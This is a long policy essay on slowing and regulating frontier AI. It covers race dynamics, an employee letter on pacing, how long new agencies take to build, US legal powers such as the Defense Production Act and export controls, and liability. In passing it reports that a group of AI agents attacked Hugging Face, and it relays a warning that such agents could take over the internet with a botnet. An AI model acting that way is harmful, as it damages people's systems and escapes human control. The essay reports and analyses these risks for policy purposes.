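*It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, a Financial Times column from the spring of 2026, cites history as grounds for pessimism. An American scientist showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and British scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer, yet effective rules came slowly or not at all. Companies fight regulation whenever governments attempt it, and the columnist thinks their shareholders will probably win. The columnist doesn't expect help from voters either, noting that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, attracted only a third as many Google searches as the footballer Mo Salah in the month before the column appeared.

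A president who slowed the AI industry might reduce the savings of millions of voters. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), companies whose value depends on expectations about AI make up about 40% of the US stock market, and their shares account for a third of the country's wealth.

Competition with China is a further obstacle. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objects to any agency that would approve models before release, because the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying, "China's gonna win if we do this." Sacks thinks slowing down would be a mistake, not that it is impossible, but if enough officials agree with him, it won't happen.

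Other fatalists think the technology has already spread too far. *Why Regulators are Unprepared for AI and May Never Catch Up*, published by the consultancy Capstone in 2024, noted that Microsoft researchers had trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters that wrote code about as well as models with ten billion. Capstone expected that rules on large training runs would not cover small models like this. Adam Cwejman, political editor of the Swedish newspaper Göteborgs-Posten, went through the political and market obstacles on a podcast and concluded that "the die is cast."

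His guest on that podcast was Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Haggstrom (2026) accepts that the obstacles exist but thinks it is premature to call them insurmountable before anyone has seriously tried to overcome them. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI yet, so people can still decide not to build one.

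The historical examples are also less bleak than the Financial Times column suggests. Tobacco regulation came late, but the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to less than 12%. Late rules can still save many lives when a harm builds up gradually, though we can't infer much from this about a sudden or permanent harm such as loss of control. Capstone's argument is similarly limited, because although small models can do plenty of damage through fraud and disinformation, the newest and least understood capabilities still appear first in a few companies' largest models.

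### Katja Grace's replies

Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, answered many of these arguments in a 2022 essay, *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She denied that the world develops every technology it can, or even every valuable one. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If small obstacles could delay penicillin for a decade, the economic forces behind a technology may be weaker than they look. But AI today attracts far more investment than penicillin did in 1930, so the comparison is weaker evidence that AI could be delayed.

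Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race. She started with a simple arms race, in which two players decide whether to build weapons. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes the other's ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then added a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. If that chance is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so when both hold back, neither gains by building.

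Her example extends to other levels of danger. Let p be the chance of destruction. When the other player holds back, building gives an expected payoff of 9(1 − p) − 11p, which is positive only if p is below 45%. Few officials think the danger is close to that high, so on these numbers they would race. But Grace made up the payoffs for illustration, and human extinction would be far worse than losing a race. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, restraint becomes stable once p is above about 8%.

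But when the other player builds, building remains the better response until p reaches 90%, no matter how bad destruction would be. Two governments that both think the risk is 20% could therefore stay in a race neither wants because each expects the other to continue. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing even if the other holds back. That description is accurate only if the leaders believe the danger is small.

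Grace thought that China's position was less fixed than Americans assumed. If only China kept the United States from slowing down, then China could propose a joint slowdown and expect the United States to agree. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI was wise, but had no strong view. Her critics worried that chips and know-how would accumulate during a slowdown, so progress would jump when it ended. They also expected restrictions to fall hardest on the companies that took safety seriously.

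Grace guessed that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, and this has since been partly tested. In September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call for slower progress, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But so far the companies have slowed down very little. In November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Google, meanwhile, had released four models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

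### Who is willing to slow down

Many of the people building frontier models want the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier," which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

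The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why so many people signed it. An early count found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, though those who didn't sign may not have been asked. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta both signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording was far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately.

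Amodei went further in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, known as recursive self-improvement, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a badly behaved group of agents might do if it were more capable. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among companies in democracies, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not want to halt training, but hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He believed that alignment research during this time, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

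The United States may not be able to gain a year or two alone. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If they slowed down for longer than that, China would catch up, unless it slowed down too or chip controls held it back. This is why chip controls are so important to his plan.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law instead. One provision would stop companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the group's model, the waiting period delays the full automation of AI research by about two months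 and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

Lifland calls the estimates for the waiting period highly uncertain, but even the largest is well under a year. He also doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which only an international agreement could provide. AI Futures would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate.

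Public opinion is a weaker obstacle than the Financial Times column implies. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. But people can support rules without basing their vote on them, so the survey doesn't show that politicians would lose votes by ignoring this majority. A smaller group feels more strongly. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence.

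Some legislators are trying to turn this support into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website, the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws asked AI companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe. Although they had already passed some of the strongest AI laws in the country, they thought the situation was too urgent to leave to legislation alone.

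The White House has refused to slow down. President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Beijing also rejected the proposal, and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two governments did agree that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so they are willing to cooperate on something. Congress may also become more receptive when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but Trump can veto what they pass.

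### How much time is left

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that made modern AI possible, has given one of the shortest estimates of the time left, "maybe a year." Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

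If they are right, governments will probably have to rely on their existing authority, including export controls, and on whatever restraint companies show when the first serious danger arrives. A new agency could still help with later dangers, since Amodei expects the potential damage to keep growing.

Forecasters at AI Futures expect the decisive change within years. Häggström cites the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, among the experts who think AI may be only a few years from taking over its own development. Superintelligence could then follow within months. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote that many experts consider such an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. The argument for starting now is strongest on this timeline, because two or three years might be enough to pass a law and hire people to enforce it, but a government that spent the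 first year deliberating might not finish.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published a forecast with a much later date. Among experts, the median estimate was an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100, and the median date, assuming it did, was 2050. Together these imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although multiplying medians is rough. On this timetable governments would have time to study the technology and replace institutions that failed. They could not rely on any compute threshold written today, because even at the slowest rate in the table it would be obsolete many years before AGI arrived.

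But the 2050 forecast is for AGI, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could run a botnet or guide someone through making a pathogen while being only average at architecture. Someone who accepts the 2050 date therefore has to estimate separately when those dangers will arrive.

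## How long new institutions take to build

Forecasts of when dangerous AI models will arrive differ by decades. It is easier to estimate how long it would take to build an institution that could deal with them, because governments have built many other institutions. The historical record makes this process look faster than it is, because agencies that never opened rarely get a written history. To partly correct for this, the table includes two failures. Most of the US dates come from official records such as FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law History* and DHS's *Brief Documentary History of the Department of Homeland Security*.

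| Institution | Trigger | Founding decision | First working day | Early staff | Older body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US approval of new drugs | Elixir sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | Law signed 25 June 1938 | Same day | 239 field inspectors and chemists in 1937 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| US Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) | Mid-air collisions, 1956 and 1958 | Law signed 23 August 1958 | 31 December 1958 | 40,000 by January 1961 | Civil Aeronautics Administration |
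| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nuclear arms race | Statute approved 23 October 1956 | 29 July 1957; first inspection 1962 | 111 professionals by June 1958 | None, apart from a preparatory commission |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Scientists' warnings from 1974; ozone hole reported May 1985 | Treaty signed 16 September 1987 | First limits 1 July 1989 | Small secretariat | UN Environment Programme |
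| US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Law signed 25 November 2002 | 24 January 2003 | About 170,000 | 22 agencies |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Financial crisis of 2008 | Law signed 21 July 2010 | 21 July 2011 | Transfers offered to 349 people | Parts of seven agencies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Rapid progress in language models | Launched 2 November 2023 | Same day | About 30 technical staff by May 2024 | Government taskforce |
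| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Law adopted June 2024 | Enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | Over 100 in the AI Office by 2025 | European Commission |
| Baruch Plan for nuclear control (failed) | Atomic bombings, August 1945 | None; proposed 14 June 1946 | None | None | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (no verification) | Fear of germ warfare | Treaty opened for signature 10 April 1972 | In force 26 March 1975; no inspections | Three-person support unit from 2007 | None |

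The US government usually opened a new body within a year of deciding to act, but reaching that decision took longer. The drug bill spent five years in Congress, and Eisenhower's proposal for a nuclear agency took almost three years to become an agreed statute. The EU was slow at both stages. It took just over three years to turn its proposal into law, and another two passed before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

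### What made some of them fast

By 1937 the drug law was already drafted and its supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments, but Congress had stalled, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). That year a Tennessee company sold a new antibacterial drug as a sweet liquid without testing it for safety. The solvent was a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. According to the FDA's *Part II*, the outcry led Congress to pass the bill and add a requirement that manufacturers prove a drug safe before selling it. The FDA already had inspectors and chemists, who had just recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons of the drug, so the rules for new drugs could take effect on the day Roosevelt signed the law.

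The FAA also had a draft and a staff, but Congress created it only after more than one disaster. According to an FAA chronology (2022), the United States had 65 mid-air collisions between 1950 and 1955. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Eleven months later Edward Curtis, an adviser to President Eisenhower, recommended an independent aviation agency. Congress set up a temporary board and asked for a permanent plan by January 1959.

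Then military jets hit two more airliners in April and May 1958, killing 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create the Federal Aviation Agency the day after the second crash, and it had 33 cosponsors by the following day. The agency opened just over seven months after he introduced the bill, but two and a half years after the Grand Canyon collision. It took over the regional structure of the Civil Aeronautics Administration, whose last head became deputy administrator.

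The Department of Homeland Security followed a similar course. A national commission recommended a homeland security agency in February 2001, and a congressman introduced a bill in March, but Congress did not act on it. A similar Senate bill stalled even after the September 11 attacks. President Bush proposed his own version in June 2002 and, without waiting for Congress to pass it, created a transition office within two weeks. The office was staffed partly from the agencies that would move into the new department, and this early start is a large part of why the department could open 60 days after he signed the law.

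Britain set up an AI institute quickly by keeping its job narrow. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the institute that November. The institute's main job was to test models, and creating it did not require an act of Parliament. It published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce began. Without legislation, however, it could not compel a company to hand over a model.

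A government that wanted an AI agency now would have many draft proposals for one, but it would inherit far fewer staff than the FAA did. The FAA took over thousands of people who already directed air traffic and certified aircraft. The closest equivalents in AI are the staff of CAISI and AISI, who know how to test models but have never run an inspectorate with legal powers.

According to its *First Annual Report of the Board of Governors to the General Conference* (1958), the IAEA, too, struggled in its first year to fill posts that required specialised knowledge of nuclear technology, then a young field, and asked member states to suggest more candidates. An AI agency would also have to compete with the salaries that AI companies pay.

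### An open agency may not be a working one

An institution's opening date can be a misleading guide to when its work began. The IAEA existed from July 1957, but its checks on nuclear material came much later. Fischer, who worked at the agency from its earliest days, writes in *Looking back* that for several years it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard." By the end of March 1958, the agency had appointed the heads of every division and unit except safeguards and inspection.

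The IAEA carried out its first inspection, of a Norwegian research reactor, in 1962, more than eight years after Eisenhower proposed the agency. The Cold War was the main cause of the delay. The agency's board spent week-long meetings on disputes such as who should represent China, and American and Soviet views on safeguards did not begin to converge until 1963. When the IAEA is cited as a precedent for building an institution quickly, the relevant date is that of the first inspection.

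The consumer bureau had similar trouble, but for a shorter time. The Treasury Secretary set its opening for the law's first anniversary (CFPB, *September 2010*), and the bureau met that deadline. But a review by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog found that about a month before opening, the bureau had filled only 19 of its 35 senior posts (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). It also had no director, and without one it could not use some of the powers Congress had given it, according to the law firm Dykema's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Alert*. Senate Republicans refused to confirm anyone, and President Obama installed a director without Senate approval in January 2012, almost 18 months after signing the law.

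Homeland Security had the opposite problem, since it inherited more staff than it could absorb. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2007), a review by Congress's auditors, found progress in every area after four years, but the department still had no comprehensive strategy for integrating its agencies. The auditors' earlier work on mergers suggested that changes of this size can take at least five to seven years, even in organisations less complicated than DHS. A department that combined every federal office with a stake in AI could face the same delay. The offices could keep doing their old jobs from the first day, but coordinating them, the reason for the merger, might take until the 2030s.

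### Whether it takes a disaster

Many people believe that only a disaster produces regulation, and all four US laws in the table did follow deaths or a financial crash. According to an older version of the FDA's history, the 1938 act was neither the first nor the last public health bill to reach a president only after a therapeutic disaster.

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case against the claim. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The expected harm was extra skin cancer over many decades, and nobody could identify a victim. Even so, the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and governments agreed on a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985.

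British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after that. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs, while researchers were still flying aircraft over Antarctica to find out what had caused the hole. So the strict version of the claim is false, because governments limited a profitable product before anyone had shown that it had hurt people.

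The image of the ozone hole was frightening and may have helped prompt action, much as a disaster would. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, disputed this, saying the talks had relied on models of the global ozone layer, not on evidence from Antarctica. Even if he was right, the Montreal Protocol offers only modest comfort for AI policy. The first limits came fifteen years after the first warning. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and chemists could develop substitutes for them to sell. Frontier AI also has few makers, but nobody has found a harmless substitute for a highly capable model.

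The EU's AI Act, the UK institute, and the state AI laws in California and New York also came about without a disaster. Disasters seem mainly to shorten debate in legislatures already considering a bill. Without a bill, or without agreement among the countries that matter, they may change very little.

The Baruch Plan failed even though it followed a disaster and built on a detailed draft. Ten months after Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch, the US representative, drew on a US report from March 1946 to propose an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto over punishments. The effort had failed by 1948, according to *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977),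 and the Soviet Union tested a bomb the next year. Governments did not agree on an international atomic agency until 1956, and it was much weaker than the one Baruch had wanted.

Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention in about three years, partly because they left out the inspections that would have made it enforceable. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. Negotiations on a way to check compliance began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. An AI treaty without verification could also be quick to sign, but it would be similarly hard to enforce.

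### Build time against the pace of AI

AI might become 64 times more capable, as measured by METR's time horizon, while a government builds an agency. Aircraft did not improve that much while Congress was creating the FAA. If the time horizon doubles every d months and an institution takes T months to build, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the meantime. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would double six times during a 24-month build, growing by a factor of 64.

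Suppose a government starts building an agency when the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, about the longest METR could reliably measure in May 2026. Two years later, the horizon would be 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time human work. If the agency opened then with tests and staff chosen for models with a 16-hour horizon, it would have to assess models capable of these much longer tasks.

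The table shows how much the horizon would grow during builds of different lengths, and at slower rates of progress.

| Build time | Doubling every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (FAA, from bill to opening) | 3.4 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 months (CFPB, from law to opening) | 8 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 8 times | 4 times |
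| 63 months (EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement) | 55,000 times | 235 times | 38 times |

The factor of 64 assumes that the four-month doubling rate holds for two years. If it slowed to one doubling every eight months, the 16-hour horizon would reach only 128 hours, or just over three working weeks. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, the horizon would grow about 30-fold over the two years instead of 64-fold, and if each were 10% shorter than the one before, it would grow about 400-fold. The 55,000 figure is not a forecast, because no one knows whether a trend in software tasks could continue for five more years or what a horizon that long would mean.

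A 64-fold longer horizon does not mean 64 times the danger, either. A model might become able to help a novice make a pathogen after one more doubling, or after ten. But with growth this fast, an agency's plans will go out of date while it is being built, as already happened in Europe. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

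Halving the build time achieves as much on this measure as halving the speed of AI progress, since only the ratio of T to d matters. Governments have more control over the build time. They can set up a transition office before the law passes, as Bush did, and fix an opening date early, as the Treasury did for the consumer bureau. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain by slowing development would cover the year the bureau needed between law and opening, but not the five years the EU took.

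Some parts of an institution also go out of date more slowly than others. A right to enter a data centre or demand a company's test results is as useful when AI can complete 1,000-hour tasks as when it can complete 16-hour ones, while a particular test may be useless within a year. The Montreal Protocol kept its rules current by letting members tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990, less than three years after agreeing to halve CFCs, members voted to phase them out entirely by 2000.

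Until a new body is ready, existing ones have to use the powers they already have. Eight days after the second collision of 1958, the Civil Aeronautics Board authorised a ban on flying by sight alone along selected high-altitude routes, whatever the weather. The first five routes were in place by mid-June, more than six months before the FAA opened. The FDA had weaker powers in 1937. It could not seize a medicine merely for being poisonous, so it recovered the elixir on the ground that the label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If the company had called it a "solution," the agency would have had no legal basis for seizing it.

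## What existing law already allows

Regulators have already used privacy law to get an AI product temporarily taken offline. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting the data to train ChatGPT and did not check users' ages. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, changed its privacy notices and controls, and restored the service about four weeks later. The authority could act without an AI law only because the problem involved personal data. If its concern had been that ChatGPT could help someone make a pathogen, it could not have used privacy law to intervene.

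Chesterman thinks most laws can govern most uses of AI, and he lists this kind of repurposing as one way to fill the remaining gaps. In Just Security, he describes how the EU first approached AI through its data-protection laws of 1995 and 2016, when the main worries were misuse of personal data and unfair profiling. Governments can also write rules for particular sectors, pass a single law for AI in general, or regulate chips.

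### Leaving AI to sector regulators

Britain's AI policy relies on existing regulators. A government white paper of March 2023 set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left those regulators to apply them. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority with banks, and the medicines regulator with medical devices that contain AI. The government did not put the principles into law or create an AI regulator.

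A financial regulator already knows how banks lend, so it may recognise an unfair lending model sooner than an AI specialist would. It also already has staff and legal powers.

US agencies have taken a similar line. In April 2023 the heads of four agencies promised to enforce existing law against companies that used AI to discriminate or deceive. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," said Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. General safety law has also worked. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change how its Autopilot software checked that drivers were paying attention. The US road-safety agency had investigated for more than two years under the same powers it uses for faulty brakes.

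In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator could examine a frontier model before any bank or hospital buys it, when the model does not yet belong to any sector. It could also take complaints that fall under more than one existing regulator, such as one from a job applicant who suspects that a screening program misused her data and discriminated against her. But it would probably know less about lending or surgery than the regulators who specialise in them. Britain could keep those regulators in charge of how people use AI and make a new body responsible for the most capable models.

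### US powers over developers

Sector regulators mostly deal with the companies that use AI. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (July 2024), the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, surveyed the US laws that might apply to its developers. The institute asked whether the government could use them to track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. Its short answer was "no." It thought that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, and that presidents should not normally create one without Congress.

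Parts of such a system might still be possible. The table matches the main powers to the six tasks.

| Power | Tasks it could serve | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Seeing | Gives no power to act on what officials learn |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Setting standards, stopping | Works only if companies agree |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Stopping | Recent presidents have used it mainly to speed up production |
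| Export controls | Stopping, coordinating across borders | Generally exempt published software |
| Emergency economic powers | Seeing, stopping | Require a foreign connection |
| Funding conditions | Setting standards, testing | A company can refuse the money |
| FTC consumer protection | Seeing, setting standards, responding to incidents | Made for consumer harms, one case at a time |

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, a term that Congress has widened repeatedly. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence, and as of 2024, its last survey of AI was in 1994. The president could use section 705 to require a developer of frontier models to report a training run or disclose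 its test results.

Lawyers disagree about how far this power extends. The institute thought the main public arguments against using it on AI were legally dubious, though it found continuous reporting unusual because each earlier survey had collected information only once. Ball and Frazier (2026) are more sceptical in *Kicking the Tires*, arguing that this part of the act exists mainly to help administer the rest, such as by finding weak points in supply chains, and that forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit neatly into any DPA power. The disagreement partly depends on what the government demands. Asking a company for test results it already has resembles an ordinary survey, but demanding the model itself so that officials can run their own tests does not. Section 705 is therefore a better basis for collecting information that companies already have than for testing their models.

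Section 708 protects companies from antitrust lawsuits over agreements the president has approved. Competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel, and the institute thought fear of such lawsuits had kept AI companies from cooperating on safety. With this protection, AI companies could share warnings about dangerous capabilities, adopt common standards, or agree on how fast to scale up their training runs. That would suit the companies whose leaders have called for slower progress, but the president can't use section 708 to make the others join.

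An agreement under section 708 also takes time to set up. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that President Trump invoked the section in 2026 so that munitions makers could work together on shortages during the war with Iran. The effort had taken nine months to reach that point, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. If an agreement among AI companies took as long and the best models' time horizons kept doubling every four months, those horizons would grow almost fivefold in the meantime.

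Title I lets the government require companies to fill its contracts before other work, and lets it allocate scarce materials. Officials could in theory reserve chips for developers that met safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work first. The institute said that using the law this way would be more aggressive than anything done before, and was unlikely. No president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid pandemic, officials used Title I to speed production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies, not to stop companies from making anything.

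A lesser-known provision of the DPA, Section 703, lets agencies hire outside the normal civil service system and pay more, which would help them compete with AI companies for experts.

The DPA has become less dependable since the institute wrote its memo. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The group also records two lapses in the last 40 years, for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Congress then revived the act until January 2026 and later until September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of an August draft of a stopgap spending act, moved the date to December 11. Trump signed the stopgap act on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*.

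If the final act kept that clause, the government's power to demand information under section 705 will lapse in December unless Congress acts again. Companies would keep their legal protection for cooperating under section 708, which the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as one of four provisions with no expiry date. Congress does not seem eager to abandon the DPA, though. A House committee approved a bill to modernise it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

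Export controls have had more effect on AI than any other power in the institute's survey. The Commerce Department can require a licence to export chips, software or data, and "export" can include showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States. It can also act immediately. On August 26, 2022, it sent Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, a letter requiring licences for certain chips bound for China and Russia, effective that day. But when the department restricted advanced chips more broadly that October, Nvidia modified two chips to comply and sold the new versions to China. The department did not restrict those versions until a year later.

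The main gap in the controls is that they generally don't apply to software that a company makes available to everyone without restrictions. A developer might therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them publicly online. Closing this gap could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software. The institute thought that weights might receive less protection than other code because they only control what a computer does and humans can't read them.

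Export controls apply more easily to closed models than to open ones. In 2024 the institute said that controls on models, as opposed to chips, could work "in theory." In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule. Anthropic nevertheless suspended two models in 2026 because of export controls.

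The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency that originates wholly or largely abroad. The president could, for example, require safety tests before an American company sells access to a model overseas. The Biden administration relied on this act when it proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who rent enough computing power to train a highly capable model. But the act does not cover a model that an American company builds and sells entirely at home. It also exempts "informational materials," and it is unclear whether that includes model weights.

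The institute also considered section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an emergency power to shut down certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Read literally, it might cover data centres, but no president has ever used it. Ball and Frazier doubt that courts would accept either law as a basis for vetting American companies' models. In February 2026, a few months before they wrote, the Supreme Court read the emergency economic powers narrowly, ruling that they do not include the power to impose tariffs.

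The government can also influence AI developers through federal contracts. The president can attach conditions to these contracts as long as the conditions are reasonably connected to economical and efficient purchasing, a test the institute calls lenient. A contract could require an outside audit before the developer releases a model. It could also forbid contractors to do business with companies that ignore the conditions, which would extend the government's influence to developers that don't sell to it. But the more a developer earns from private customers, the more easily it can turn the contracts down.

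The FTC can sue companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. In a series of data security cases, it reached settlements that required companies to improve their practices and accept outside audits. Several also required them to delete models built with illegally collected data. The institute suggested that the FTC could develop AI safety standards case by case in the same way. Under section 6(b), the FTC can also demand confidential information from companies without accusing them of anything. By September 2026 it was investigating several AI companies. But it has little experience with dangers such as weapons development, and commentators quoted by the institute consider section 5 an "awkward tool" for dealing with them.

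The FTC's approach also changes with its leaders. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake customer reviews, for giving people the means to deceive. It set the order aside in December 2025, after the Trump administration told it to review cases that might burden AI innovation.

None of these powers clearly lets officials test an American company's model before it goes on sale in the United States, or block the sale if the model fails. The institute's "no" therefore still holds for the most important part of licensing. Export controls come closest, but they are weakest for the release of open weights, where a mistake would be permanent.

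### Damages after the fact

Courts can act without help from a regulator. People whom a model has harmed can sue its developer for negligence. They generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused their injury. They can also claim that the model was a defective product, for example because a safer design was available. If they win, they receive damages meant to make up for the loss.

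American courts have begun to hear such cases. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

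Lawsuits respond to harm, but the threat of one can also prevent it, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Lawsuits can also reveal internal documents, and judgments can gradually establish what reasonable care means. Courts need much less advance knowledge of how models work than a licensing agency does.

This incentive fails when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than its $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $500 million. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be well worth its cost to society, but the company would expect to lose money on it.

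More generally, if a company has assets A and its model has probability p of causing harm greater than A, its expected payment is p × A. Making the harm ten times larger would not change that figure. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the expected payment would fall to $250 million. Proof would be especially hard for an open-weight model, because the developer could blame whoever altered it.

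Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large disasters. The United States requires nuclear power companies to buy insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is less than 2% of the loss in the example. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the AI companies they covered.

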